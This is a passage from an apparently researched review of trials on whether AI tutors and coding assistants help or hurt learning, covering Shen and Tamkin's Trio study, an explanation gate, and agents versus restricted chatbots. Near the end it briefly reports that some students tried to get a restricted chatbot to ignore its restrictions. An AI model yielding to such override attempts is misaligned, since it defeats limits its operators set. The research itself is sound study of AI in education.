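Students took the test soon after each lesson, and it was meant to measure what they could do alone. The preprint describes no safeguard against using AI for the test after the home lesson, but students had little reason to cheat because the score didn't affect their grades. A bigger limitation is that nobody used an ordinary chatbot. The trial shows that a well-prepared AI tutor can beat a good class for a single lesson, but not whether the tutor's reticence contributed. Kestin and colleagues mainly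 credit personal feedback and letting students set their own pace. The abstract of the 2025 journal version, *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, says that students learned "significantly more", no longer that they learned more than twice as much.

A 2025 trial on Eedi, a British mathematics platform, compared human tutors with LearnLM, a model Google trained specially for teaching. The LearnLM team and Eedi describe the trial, which involved 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five schools, in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025). When students got a question wrong, those in the comparison group saw a pre-written hint, and the others chatted with either a human tutor or LearnLM. Human tutors checked every message that LearnLM drafted and approved 76% of them with at most a tiny change.

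Students corrected the original mistake much more often after chatting with LearnLM (93%) or a human tutor (91%) than after getting a written hint (65%). Their results on the first question of the next topic are more interesting, because they answered it before any help was available. They got it right 66% of the time after LearnLM, 61% after a human tutor and 56% after a hint. LearnLM's 5.5-point lead over human tutors has a 95% interval from −1.4 to +12.4, so it may be due to chance. Its lead over written hints is much more certain. Eedi cautions in its newsletter that the trial is not definitive proof. No group received finished answers, so the trial compares ways of teaching but doesn't test teaching against giving students the answer.

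When tutors changed LearnLM's drafts, their most common reason was pacing, in 44% of cases. LearnLM kept prompting students to think further about the problem after they had the answer and wanted to leave. If teenagers in a mathematics lesson lose patience with this, a developer with a deadline will lose patience sooner.

Google then ran a much larger trial in Sierra Leone with Fab AI, an education organisation, and reported it in *Teaching with Gemini* (2026). The trial covered 1,763 students in 48 classes. For eight weeks, half the classes spent about half of their mathematics lessons using Guided Learning, a mode of Google's Gemini assistant that favours questions over answers. The other classes had their normal lessons. An outside firm wrote and ran the final test, and teachers had instructions not to use Gemini outside the designated lessons, so the test was effectively unassisted. The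 Guided Learning classes scored 0.258 SD higher (95% interval 0.027 to 0.488), which would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th.

Some of the gain may come from the structure of the lessons rather than from Gemini alone. Teachers planned each lesson, pupils shared a device in pairs, and the class discussed the material afterwards. Still, the conversations were quite unlike those with GPT Base. Gemini gave a direct solution in only 2% of its messages, and *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) reports that the share of questions in which students sought solutions fell from 25% in the first week to 10% in the last.

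Students who started with stronger mathematical skills gained more. The benefit grew by 0.195 SD for each standard deviation of initial skill, so a student one standard deviation below average would gain only about 0.06 SD. Cognitive load theory would predict this for a tutor that mostly asks questions, since weaker students need more explanation before questions help them. There are other possible reasons, and the LearnLM team suspects motivation, reading ability and experience with computers.

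More trials are under way. Eedi's *Launched* announces one with 1,525 students and four groups, and J-PAL's *Bridging the Gap* describes another for the 2026–27 school year with around 5,900.

### Ordinary ChatGPT can also help

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that unrestricted AI doesn't always harm learning, which complicates the case for changing how assistants behave. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half could use any AI tool, with ChatGPT already open. The others had the web and a library site but no AI. All of them then took a test without any resources, and a week later they took another and wrote a second essay.

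Students with AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the immediate test, or 0.28 SD. Cheating may explain part of this gain, because more of them admitted to breaking the rules during that test, and without those students the gain falls to 0.15 SD. A week later, when nobody broke the rules, the lead was 3.9 points, or 0.21 SD. Chance alone would produce a lead at least that large about 7% of the time.

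The average includes students who used AI in different ways. Contractor and Reyes read the chat logs and found that 61% of the students who used AI worked with it, mostly by asking for explanations, while 9% only had it do the work and 27% did both. The students who only had it do the work submitted by far the best essays in the first session. A week later, without AI, they had lost that advantage, and their test scores were slightly below those of students who had never had AI. This group was very small, and because its members chose their own approach, they may have been less interested to begin with.

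Experiments that steer people towards one habit or the other are better evidence. Contractor and Reyes found six in which everyone used the same AI tool, and in four of them the steering raised later test scores. *Guidance Over Adoption* (Gallegos, 2026) tested a study assistant in an econometrics course in Chile, and written advice on how to use the tool was enough to raise scores by 0.22 SD. The hints in Turkey raised scores by 0.18 SD relative to GPT Base. If a page of advice does as much as a redesigned tutor, it's a serious alternative to assistants that teach, and much cheaper. But the students in Chile were taking a course with exams, so they had a strong reason to follow the advice.

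### From the exam to the job

Of these trials, the one in Turkey is the closest to a developer's work. Developers have a task to finish, and the employer sees whether it's finished. In the trial, practice scores counted towards students' grades, so a correct answer helped them however they got it. The exam right after the practice counted too, yet students with GPT Base mostly asked for answers. Developers don't usually have an exam coming, so it's hard to see why they would copy less.

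In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, AI users spent a smaller share of their time writing and a larger share reading and searching, but they worked just as long overall as people without AI. In an office, a developer who saves half an hour will normally start the next task instead. Contractor and Reyes cite a study by Strömberg and colleagues of Chinese secondary students, who could stop their homework early. The AI users who finished fastest accounted for most of the loss in exam scores, while those who took as long as students without AI did equally well in the exams. An assistant at work could therefore explain things very well and still teach little, because nobody has set aside time for the explanations.

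Withholding answers depends on students having no easy alternative. In the Turkish and Sierra Leonean classrooms, the cautious tutor was the only AI that students were allowed to use, but a programmer can open another assistant in seconds. Even in the small programming course where Azimi rationed hints for *AI Literacy Over Tool Design* (2026), some students who got stuck looked at the screens of classmates who had unrestricted AI.

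The school tutors also had an advantage over an assistant in a real codebase, because teachers had already chosen and solved the problems and, in Turkey and on Eedi, listed the likely mistakes. The choice of problems matters in itself. The Mack Institute's *Hamsa Bastani and Angel Tsai-Hsuan Chung On More Effective Classroom AI* describes a later experiment in which everyone had the same AI tutor, but some students got problems in an order adapted to their progress. Those students scored 0.15 SD higher on the exam. At work, tasks come in whatever order the business needs them, so a developer may use `await` once and then not again for months.

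The older findings on memory are easier to apply to coding assistants, because the assistant doesn't have to refuse anything. It could write the enrolment function straight away and, once the work is done, ask the programmer what the page will show if the server rejects the request. Recalling the answer takes a minute and doesn't delay the task. None of these trials tested such a question on working programmers, and many would no doubt skip it.

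Evidence from real jobs is thin and mixed. Contractor and Reyes mention customer-support agents who appear to have learned from AI suggestions. They also mention an experiment by Autor and colleagues in which patent lawyers used an AI drafting assistant. Using it improved the work that senior lawyers later did without it, but not the work of junior lawyers. This seems to conflict with expertise reversal, which suggests that complete solutions help novices most. But a finished draft doesn't explain why each clause is there. Senior lawyers can supply the reasons, while junior ones may see only a document that looks right. If finished code has the same effect, it would teach the least to junior developers, who are supposed to become the next auditors.

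## Experiments comparing programmers with and without AI help

The best-known experiment on whether programmers learn less with AI is Shen and Tamkin's, from January 2026. Their participants knew Python but had never used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for asynchronous programming. Developers often have to learn a new library on the job, and using Trio requires the same understanding as the `await` in the enrolment function.

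### An hour with an unfamiliar library

The 52 participants all used Python at least once a week and had tried AI assistants before. After a short warm-up without AI, they had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, writing a timer that prints a line every second while other functions run and writing a function that fetches records and handles missing ones. Everyone got written instructions and could search the web. A randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant running on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete, correct solution to either task on request, so a newer model wouldn't have helped much more.

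Participants took a quiz on Trio immediately afterward, without AI. According to Anthropic, they knew the quiz was coming, but the experimenters encouraged them to work as fast as they could. Everyone received $150 whatever their score.

Anthropic's text gives average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without, but its chart shows about 65% without AI, which is probably right. Shen and Tamkin report a gap of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz and call this 17%, but it is 15.4%. The latest version of their paper, from February 2026, lists corrections only to a link and a table of participants' backgrounds.

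This slip doesn't change the conclusion. The gap is 0.738 standard deviations (Cohen's d), with p = 0.010, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in about one in a hundred such experiments. Its true size is much less certain. With 26 people in each group, these figures imply a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 7 points, or 4% to 27% of the quiz.

Participants with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.391). Some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The time limit probably made the measured saving smaller, since four people without AI ran out of time on the second task and everyone with AI finished it.

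More than half of the participants had at least seven years of coding experience, though Anthropic describes them as mostly junior. Those without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience, so the lower scores with AI don't seem to be confined to novices. The two groups may have started out slightly unequal. Before the study, six people in the group without AI answered all five questions about asynchronous programming correctly, compared with three in the AI group. Shen and Tamkin adjusted for how long people took on the warm-up, which barely changed the result (d = 0.725), but the warm-up involved no asynchronous code.

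The gap was narrowest on code reading and widest on debugging questions, which is bad news for auditing. A plausible reason is that participants without AI ran into more errors during the tasks, a median of three compared with one for participants with AI. Some of the errors came from misunderstanding Trio itself. For example, Python warns when a program calls an asynchronous function and never awaits it, which is the fault behind the ghost course. People who paste in correct code never see that warning, so they miss the chance to fix it on their own, which would probably teach them what `await` does.

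Shen and Tamkin offer this as a hypothesis. Their experiment can't confirm it because people without AI also spent more time actively writing code, and either difference could have produced the better scores. The plan Shen and Tamkin registered in advance also didn't include the breakdown by type of question.

Participants were partly aware of the effect on their learning. Those without AI rated their own learning higher, and some of those with AI wrote afterwards that they had been lazy or still had gaps in their understanding. The Turkish students who copied answers from GPT Base had not noticed an effect on their learning.

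### Cheating in the pilots

Shen and Tamkin ran four pilot studies first, and two of them failed because people cheated. In the first, which had 39 participants, 35% of those who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, with 107 participants and a stricter warning, about 25% still did, and some used it for the quiz too. Shen and Tamkin then switched to a recruitment platform that allowed screen recording, and the recordings showed no AI use by the comparison group or during the quiz.

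If a quarter of the comparison group secretly uses AI, the two groups become more alike, and a real loss of learning looks smaller or disappears from the results. If people use AI on the final test, the test no longer measures what they know. So a finding of "no difference" from an unsupervised online trial is weak evidence that AI does no harm.

The last pilot, with 20 participants, produced a much larger gap (d = 1.7) than the main study. But many participants without AI struggled with ordinary Python syntax, and only 60% of the group without AI finished both tasks, compared with 90% of the group with AI. The main study's smaller gap is the fairer estimate, because Shen and Tamkin had added syntax hints so that participants would spend their time on Trio.

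### Six ways of using the assistant

From the screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin sorted the AI users into six patterns. The groups add up to 24 of the 26 people.

| Pattern | What they did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI delegation | Asked only for code and pasted it in | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Progressive AI reliance | Asked a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
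| Iterative AI debugging | Had the assistant fix or check their code again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Generation, then comprehension | Got the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Hybrid code-explanation | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

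The twelve people in the three high-scoring patterns averaged 69%, about the same as the participants without AI. They took about 23 minutes, compared with about 24 for the twelve people in the low-scoring patterns. These results suggest, but don't prove, that AI users lose nothing as long as they ask for explanations, and that asking takes no extra time.

The table can't support that, because participants chose how to use the assistant. A developer who already partly understands asynchronous code can ask a good conceptual question and fix the errors alone, and would probably have done well on the quiz with any tool. A developer who doesn't understand the code may repeatedly ask the assistant to repair it, then fail the quiz for the same reason. In "progressive reliance", people may have handed over the second task because the first had gone badly. In each case, how well people were learning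 would have affected how they used the assistant, as well as the reverse.

The groups are also tiny. The most striking score, 86%, is the average of two people. If one of them had lost five more of the 27 points, the average would have been 77%. Shen and Tamkin worked out the patterns from the same recordings, so sorting the 24 people differently could give a different ranking.

Of the 25 AI users with a usable recording, 21 asked for an explanation at least once, but the group as a whole still learned less than the people without AI. Some participants typed out the assistant's code by hand instead of pasting it. They took about as long as people without AI and scored no better than those who pasted, so typing out the code doesn't seem to teach much. These comparisons have the same weakness as the table, because participants chose for themselves how to copy code and what to ask.

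Anthropic says that the patterns don't establish a causal link. They are a good source of ideas for an experiment. To test whether asking for explanations helps, researchers would have to give all participants finished code and require a randomly chosen group to ask about it.

### What students remember of their own programs

Bergh and Vassar reported a similar loss in September 2026 among first-year computer science students at an Australian university. They analysed results from 55 students, who had half an hour to complete three short programs in C. Students could use either ChatGPT (GPT-4.5) or Google with its AI features switched off. Automatic tests graded the programs.

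The ChatGPT users scored 89% on the programs and the others 69%. Everyone then answered ten open questions from memory, and answered the same questions again 48 hours later. The ChatGPT users scored 41% the first time and 39% the second, compared with 53% and 52% for the others. Both gaps in question scores are about three quarters of a standard deviation, almost the same as Shen and Tamkin's, and neither is likely to be due to chance.

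For the first question, students had to write down a line of code from their own submission. Immediately afterwards, 85% of the students without AI could do so accurately, but only 48% of those with ChatGPT could. Two days later, 41% of the ChatGPT users couldn't recall any line, compared with 4% of those without AI.

Programmers can remember their own code without having learned a skill they can apply to other code. A beginner may remember the line `await saveEnrolment(student, course)` word for word without knowing why the `await` is there, while an experienced developer may forget the line and still notice a missing `await` in another function.

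Bergh and Vassar's ten questions mixed general programming concepts with details of the submitted solutions, so the total score can't show how much of the gap was in transferable knowledge. People remember less of what they didn't write, as the older experiments on word pairs would predict. That is a problem if they have to maintain the program the next week. The study had no coding task without AI, so it didn't test whether they would also do worse on a different program.

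Students without AI worked for 24.1 minutes on average and ChatGPT users for 16.4, so the ChatGPT users may have remembered less simply because they spent less time with the code. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the two groups worked for nearly the same time and a gap still appeared, so shorter practice can't fully explain both gaps. But it could explain much of this one, and at work programmers use assistants to save time.

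The two groups forgot at about the same rate, and the gap between them did not change significantly over the 48 hours (p = 0.391). So the ChatGPT users seem to have learned less from the start, rather than forgotten faster. But the first quiz gave both groups practice recalling the material, which may have slowed their forgetting.

### Beginners who kept up without the AI

An older and much longer experiment found no such loss. Kazemitabaar, Chow and colleagues (*Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners*, 2023) taught Python to 69 children aged 10 to 17 who had never written code as text. The children attended ten 90-minute online sessions over three weeks, and about half could use Codex, an early OpenAI model that turned a sentence into code.

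The children with Codex handed in its code unchanged on nearly half of the tasks where they used it. They scored 80% on the code-writing tasks during training, compared with 44% for the children without it, and took about three and a half minutes per task instead of six.

A day after training ended, everyone took a test without Codex or the documentation. The two groups did about equally well on writing code, with 61% for the Codex group and 63% for the group trained without it. On another test a week later, the Codex group led by 59% to 50% on writing code and 48% to 35% on modifying it. Neither lead was statistically significant, so the safe conclusion is that Codex did no detectable harm and may have helped.

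This result can be reconciled with the two later trials because, after every writing task, the children had to modify the finished program themselves, without Codex. A child who had pasted in a loop without reading it then had to change it. Kazemitabaar and colleagues acknowledge that the children may have learned Python from these modification tasks. Following each writing task with a modification task resembles Sweller and Cooper's pairing of worked examples with problems.

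Children in the comparison group also saw finished code, because after spending the minimum time on a writing task they could skip it and receive the correct solution as the starting point for the modification task. Both groups got personal feedback from instructors. The experiment therefore compared two decent ways of teaching Python, one of which included an AI system. It is poor evidence about the effects of delivering code without any teaching.

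The children who gained from Codex already knew the basic ideas. Before the Python lessons, all the children took a test on Scratch, a language for building programs from blocks. Among the higher scorers on that test, the Codex group got 86% on the writing tasks a week after the course, compared with 63% for those without Codex. Among the lower scorers, the figures were 34% and 36%. Each subgroup had only 16 to 18 children, so the contrast may partly be due to chance.

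It does fit the result for patent lawyers, however. Only the senior ones did better work after using finished drafts. Codex didn't explain its code either, as one child complained, and children who had learned what a loop is in Scratch were better able to work out the Python themselves.

### How a null average can hide losses

*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies of people learning to program, with a total of 1,069 participants. On average, AI raised exam scores by 0.14 standard deviations, but the 95% interval runs from −0.18 to 0.47, so the result is compatible with a modest gain, a small loss or no effect.

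The average combines studies with two kinds of exam. In three of them, students with AI could also use it in the exam, and they scored 0.76 standard deviations higher, as would be expected with that help. The other seven are the relevant ones for learning, because nobody had AI in the exam. Their effect was −0.06 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.36 to 0.24.

Maier and colleagues stopped searching on 5 December 2025, so their pool doesn't include Shen and Tamkin's trial or Bergh and Vassar's. By a rough calculation, adding both would lower the average for exams without AI to around −0.2, and the interval would still include zero. So the missing trials don't fully explain the disagreement.

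The better explanation is that the effect differs from one setting to another. An interval from −0.36 to 0.24 shows how uncertain the average is. It doesn't show how widely individual studies vary around that average, and they vary a great deal. Maier and colleagues estimate the variance of the true effects at 0.25, which means a standard deviation of 0.5. Whether the exam allowed AI explains about 45% of that variance. What remains is a standard deviation of about 0.37 among studies with the same kind of exam. Combining this with the uncertainty in the average gives a plausible range for the true effect in a new study without AI in the exam:

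−0.06 ± 1.96 × √(0.37² + 0.15²) ≈ −0.85 to +0.72

Losses of about three quarters of a standard deviation fall within this range, near the bottom. The average effect can be near zero even if AI does substantial harm in one setting and some good in another. The calculation is crude because it relies on only a few studies, but it shows that two trials that found losses are consistent with an average near zero.

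Those two negative trials may be near the bottom because participants had only one session with the material. The assistant could do all the work in that session, and participants took a test on that same work within the hour. Eight of the ten studies that Maier and colleagues pooled took place in courses. Students in a course may also attend classes, do other exercises and revise for the exam, so an assistant replaces only some of their practice.

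But short experiments don't always find a loss. Contractor and Reyes summarise a trial by Bassner and colleagues in which students at the Technical University of Munich did a 90-minute Java exercise. Students with unrestricted ChatGPT did better on the exercise and no worse on a later supervised test without AI (−0.01 standard deviations). The analysis included 275 students, more than either of the trials that found a loss, but the trial began with 452, and excluding so many can make the groups less comparable. In two laboratory experiments by Lehmann and colleagues, German students who had practised Python with ChatGPT scored 0.25 and 0.42 standard deviations higher on a coding test without assistance. Neither gain was statistically significant, and in one experiment copying and pasting was accidentally blocked, which may have forced students to engage with the code.

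Nobody has shown why these results differ from Shen and Tamkin's. The instruction to work as fast as possible and the type of question may both have mattered. People who had never had to fix an error would do badly on a quiz with many debugging questions, but might not on a test of simple coding tasks.

The quality of the older studies is another reason not to be too reassured by the average. Six of the ten that Maier and colleagues included used quasi-experimental designs, in which the groups may have differed from the start. Studies with a higher risk of bias also tended to report larger benefits, though this difference could be due to chance. Results are more favourable, however, when trials from all subjects are combined. Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 randomized trials in which students took a test without assistance, and found that AI raised scores by an average of 0.19 standard deviations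 (95% interval 0.08 to 0.29). They included only studies of students, so Shen and Tamkin's study of developers did not qualify.

Together, the trials suggest that the risk to learning is greatest when the assistant does exactly the work that would have taught the programmer something and no other practice follows. This is more typical of a developer with a deadline than of a student in a course, so Shen and Tamkin's small experiment may predict what happens at work better than an average over ten studies of students. The trials don't show that AI generally stops people from learning to program.

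### Agents, professionals and longer periods

Both negative trials used chat assistants that were old by late 2026. Shen and Tamkin suspect that agents may cause a larger loss. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), the closest test so far, found that students with an agent understood their own code much less well than students whose chatbot gave only short, generic snippets. The trial had no group without AI and didn't test whether students could handle an unrelated program.

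There is even less evidence on long periods of professional use. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed 95 professional engineers over six months about how AI affected their focus, productivity and experience of work. The engineers described a shift towards directing, evaluating and correcting AI output, but their impressions can't show whether they became better or worse at these tasks.

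No published trial seems to have given working developers agents for several months and then tested them without AI on unfamiliar code. The result would be hard to predict from an hour with Trio. A developer who starts by pasting in code might use the library for a year, meet the errors that the assistant prevented on the first day, and catch up with colleagues who learned it by hand. That could happen with a chat assistant, since the developer still has to run the program and deal with what goes wrong. An agent runs the program itself and fixes most errors before the developer sees them, so the developer might work for a year without having to learn why a call needs an `await`.

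## Experiments on coding assistants that hint, withhold or ask for explanations

Researchers have built assistants that leave some of the work to the developer by answering with hints and questions, supplying only fragments of code, or making users explain code before applying it. Trials of these assistants are the most direct evidence on whether teaching works better than just providing the code. But most of the trials are small, nearly all the participants were students, and only some trials included an assistant that simply wrote the code.

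### The explanation gate

Sankaranarayanan's trial of the explanation gate produced the most encouraging result. Of its 78 participants, 53 were undergraduates and 25 had recently finished a programming boot camp. They could write a loop and a function in JavaScript but had no professional experience with React, a library for building web pages. They had 90 minutes to make a course scheduler with a login page, a list of courses, enrolment and a check for clashing times. Sankaranarayanan randomly assigned them to write it by hand with React's documentation, use Claude 3.5 Sonnet freely in the Cursor editor, or use the same model with the gate.

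In the gated version, clicking "Apply" opened a box over the editor. The code was inserted only after the participant had explained it, including how it updated the page's data, and GPT-4o had accepted the explanation. If the participant edited the file directly, the add-on undid the edit.

Participants reached the gate between six and seven times on average and needed an average of 2.4 attempts each time. Of the rejected answers, 62% only restated the participant's request or repeated names from the code. About half of the encounters ended on the second attempt, after one round of guiding questions from GPT-4o. The median participant spent 14.2 minutes at the gate in total, or roughly two minutes per encounter.

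Sankaranarayanan then switched off the AI for everyone and introduced the ghost-course fault by deleting the `await` and the code that undid a failed enrolment. Participants had 30 minutes to fix it.

| | By hand | Free use of AI | AI with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the finished program | 65.2% | 92.4% | 89.1% |
| Average building time | 88.4 min | 48.2 min | 64.6 min |
| Repaired the fault without AI | 18 of 26 | 6 of 26 | 16 of 26 |

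The gate therefore cost about 16 minutes and no detectable loss of quality, since chance could easily produce the three-point difference in program scores. In return, 62% of the gated group could repair the program, compared with 23% of those who had used AI freely. A rough 95% interval for that 38-point gap is:

0.385 ± 1.96 × √(0.615 × 0.385 / 26 + 0.231 × 0.769 / 26) ≈ 0.14 to 0.63

So the gate very probably helped on this test, but the benefit could be anywhere from 14 to 63 points. The same calculation comparing the gated group with the hand coders gives a range from 33 points worse to 18 points better, which is too wide to conclude that the gate preserved everything people learn by writing code themselves. The hand coders also had a smaller program to search, because they had completed only 42% of the requirements.

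A more serious weakness is that the gate's question closely matched the test. Participants had to explain repeatedly how their code updated the page's data, and then repair a fault in that kind of update. Sankaranarayanan's example of a passing answer includes the point that `await` makes the app wait for the database. Practice like this was bound to help participants fix a missing `await`, but it might not have helped them fix a fault in the check for clashing times.

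Participants took the test straight after the building session, so the trial didn't measure what they remembered beyond about two hours. It also lacked a group that had to wait two minutes for each piece of code without explaining it. Sankaranarayanan acknowledges that the interruption itself may have contributed to the result, for instance by giving people time to read. The study also had only one author and tested only one fault. The published statistics contain at least one small error (the repair counts give a chi-squared value of about 12.7, not 13.8), which doesn't threaten the result but is another reason for a second team to repeat the trial. The software and protocol needed to do so are public.

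Even so, this trial supports a stronger conclusion than the patterns Shen and Tamkin found in their recordings. In both studies, AI users who chose to ask for explanations did better. In Sankaranarayanan's free-AI group, the six participants who succeeded at the repair had sent an average of 4.2 requests for explanation, compared with 0.4 for the twenty who failed. But those who asked for more explanations may have understood more to begin with. The gate avoids this problem because participants didn't choose whether to explain.

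In a survey afterwards, 72% of the gated group said they had at first found the gate annoying or an obstacle. But 64% of those who repaired the fault said the gate was the only reason they had known where to look. One participant was about to click "Apply" when the box appeared, and only then realised they didn't know why the page was updating.

### Seven other ways to make people think about code

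The gate is one design among many. Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code*, tried seven others. Their comparison group got finished code with a detailed explanation, which students were free to ignore. The other students had to do one of the following before they could use the code:

- type over each line while reading what it did
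- put the scrambled lines back in order
- find and fix three or four errors that the AI had planted
- write the code from an outline in near-English
- answer questions about parts of the code
- work out each step before seeing the line that carried it out ("Lead-and-Reveal")
- step through the finished code and predict the values of its variables ("Trace-and-Predict")

In the first study, 82 students from a university data structures course did four tasks with the AI and then wrote two similar programs without it. Those who used Lead-and-Reveal scored 58 on average, compared with 32 for those who received code with an explanation. The Trace-and-Predict and scrambled-lines groups each averaged 54. These differences are big, but each group had only 10 or 11 students. Even the largest difference had a p-value of 0.058, above the threshold of 0.007 that the researchers had set because they were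 making seven comparisons.

The second study was a better test. Another 42 students each used improved versions of Lead-and-Reveal and Trace-and-Predict, and plain code with an explanation, on three different topics. They later filled in missing lines of similar programs without AI. This time students scored lowest after Lead-and-Reveal, with 55, compared with 58 after the plain version and 64 after Trace-and-Predict. Again, none of the differences was statistically significant. Each student spent little time with each technique, so the study could have missed a modest benefit, but the apparent near-doubling of scores in the first study was probably mostly luck.

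Kazemitabaar and colleagues nevertheless call Lead-and-Reveal the most effective technique. Their main reason is that students' confidence in their own ability matched their later scores somewhat better after using it (a correlation of 0.26, versus 0.16 for the plain version). Auditors would benefit from knowing the limits of their understanding, because they could then ask a colleague for help. But both correlations are weak, and the researchers tested only whether each differed from zero, not whether one was higher than the other.

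These results are much less favourable to teaching than the gate's. One reason may be that the students in the comparison group received an explanation with their code, whereas Sankaranarayanan's free-AI group had to ask for one. The tests also differed, since writing a new program requires more than repairing a familiar one, and none of the techniques pointed to the answer as directly as the gate's question did. The technique most like the gate, answering questions about the code, wasn't among the three best. It showed the correct answer after three failed attempts, and one participant complained that it explained "little bits" of the code but not the whole.

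Students were most frustrated by the technique in which the assistant planted errors in its code for them to find. They rated their frustration at 73 out of 100, compared with 47 for plain code with an explanation. Six of the eleven students who used the technique said that the errors confused them, and others noticed that the hint button eventually revealed the corrections. People who are trying to finish a task may not welcome an assistant that deliberately adds errors. As practice for auditing code, the exercise might work better in a course, where finding the errors is the task.

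Retyping the code was slow and tended to go with lower scores. Shen and Tamkin's participants who retyped the assistant's code also gained nothing from it, so retyping seems to be a waste of time.

### Explanations that nobody has to read

The simplest way for an assistant to teach is to explain the code it delivers. No trial seems to have given one group finished code and another group the same code with an explanation, then tested both groups without AI.

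The closest experiment is a trial of Ivie, a tool that places short explanations beside newly generated code. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (2025) reports that programmers answered 90.2% of comprehension questions correctly with Ivie and 65.0% with an ordinary chatbot in the editor. That is a large improvement, given that users only had to read the explanations. However, the chatbot could also explain code when asked, so the trial mostly shows that explanations help more when they appear next to the code without a request. The trial measured understanding of the code at hand, and programmers who understand a function with notes beside it may still be unable to write or check a similar one a week later.

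Kazemitabaar and colleagues' comparison group suggests that this is a real danger. Some of those students said the AI's explanations had helped them grasp the main ideas. But most said that getting the solution directly didn't teach them much, and one couldn't apply the code after interacting with it so little. The group averaged 32 in the first study, close to the lowest of the eight averages.

Three experiments by Gajos and a colleague, which Kazemitabaar and colleagues cite, suggest a possible reason. People in these experiments made choices about nutrition with an AI's help. They learned more when the AI explained the relevant facts without recommending an answer, because they had to reach the conclusion themselves. A coding assistant could withhold the answer in the same way by explaining what happens when a server refuses a request and leaving the user to decide what the page should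 do.

### Snippets instead of an agent

Balepur and colleagues compared a strict form of withholding with a coding agent. They asked 54 computer science students to build "zic-zac-zoe", a variant of noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board, where each player places two symbols per turn. Half had an agent that edited their files and summarised its changes. The others had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only syntax help and generic examples of at most five lines. Both ran on GPT-4.1. The students had 50 minutes and didn't know that they would be asked questions afterwards, which makes the experiment more like ordinary work than one where people expect a quiz.

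The agent's users finished sooner and met more of the requirements. Then each student answered up to twelve questions about their own program, which another model had written to fit their code. The questions were of four types:

| Question | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these functions, elements and styles are in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
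| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this piece of code changed? | 74% | 75% |

Averaged over the four types, the agent's users answered about 67% of questions correctly and the chatbot's users about 84%. But the types don't matter equally to an auditor. By far the largest gap is in recognising one's own code, where guessing would give 50%. People naturally recognise what they have typed, and an auditor doesn't need to tell two equivalent versions apart. The gap in explaining what code is for is more worrying, because someone who doesn't know the purpose of a function can't judge whether it works. The groups did equally well at predicting the effect of a change, which comes closest to tracing a fault. Balepur and colleagues suggest that those questions may have been too easy, or that agent users still understood how their website behaved.

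The chatbot users also had less code to know. Their main file averaged 83 lines, compared with 125 for the agent's users, partly because they had implemented fewer features. The gap remained after a statistical adjustment for how well each program met the requirements, so the difference in completeness probably doesn't explain all of it.

After the questions, everyone had 20 minutes to add a reset button, coloured symbols and a new way to win. All of them used the restricted chatbot, so nobody could leave the work to an agent. Agent users scored about 4 percentage points higher on average, with a 95% interval from 16 points lower to 24 points higher. Balepur and colleagues' analysis attributes this small difference to two opposing effects. Starting from a better program raised agent users' scores by about 18 points, while understanding it less well lowered them by about 20. The analysis assumes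 that the programs' quality and the students' understanding caused the later scores, which the experiment didn't establish because it randomized only the tool. The experiment did establish that agent users did no noticeably worse on a small extension to a small program, despite understanding the program less well. The result could be different for a fault in a large program that somebody wrote months ago.

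#### Reviewing, prompting and comments

Assistants would have less need to withhold code if careful review kept people's understanding intact. The seven agent users who approved changes file by file got 78% of the comprehension questions right, compared with 66% for the twenty who clicked "Accept All" and 62% for the six who let changes through by sending another request. Some students did more than one of these. The careful reviewers still scored below the chatbot group's average. They had also scored higher on a web programming test before the experiment, so prior skill may explain part of their lead over the other agent users.

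How students wrote requests mattered in a similar way. Those who pasted in the task's requirements averaged 65%, while those who translated them into programming terms averaged 74%, although the two groups had nearly the same background scores. Balepur and colleagues propose that agents could ask users who paste in requirements to reword them in technical terms. This might help, but perhaps the students who used technical terms could do so because they already understood their program. Making others use them wouldn't necessarily produce the same understanding.

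In Balepur and colleagues' study, agent users understood their programs less well when more of the lines were comments, the plain-language notes in code. Earlier experiments found that comments can help. *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (2025) describes one by Takang and colleagues in which comments made programs easier to understand, and another by Nurvitadhi and colleagues in which comments on individual methods helped but comments on whole classes didn't. Those experimenters controlled which code had comments. In Balepur and colleagues' study, the agent wrote the comments, and it may have written more for students who asked for more or struggled more, so the correlation is not a good reason to remove comments. Comments may have limits, though. They showed one student where to add new features, but the student had never fully reviewed the program and still found it hard to understand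 as a whole.

#### Students wanted the agent anyway

Students could tell that the agent left them with a weaker understanding, and their ratings of their own understanding matched their test results fairly well. They still preferred the agent to the chatbot. Even those who had just used the chatbot rated the agent 3.9 out of 5 as a choice for future tasks, compared with 2.7 for the chatbot and 1.9 for working without AI. They rated being able to switch between the agent and the chatbot 4.1. One student called the chatbot totally useless, and another saw its value for learning but wondered why anyone should learn something the AI could build. Five of the 27 chatbot users tried to get it to ignore its restrictions.

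So people may reject a restricted assistant even when they know how it helps them. Telling users that an agent harms their understanding probably won't change many users' preferences, since these students had already noticed the harm.

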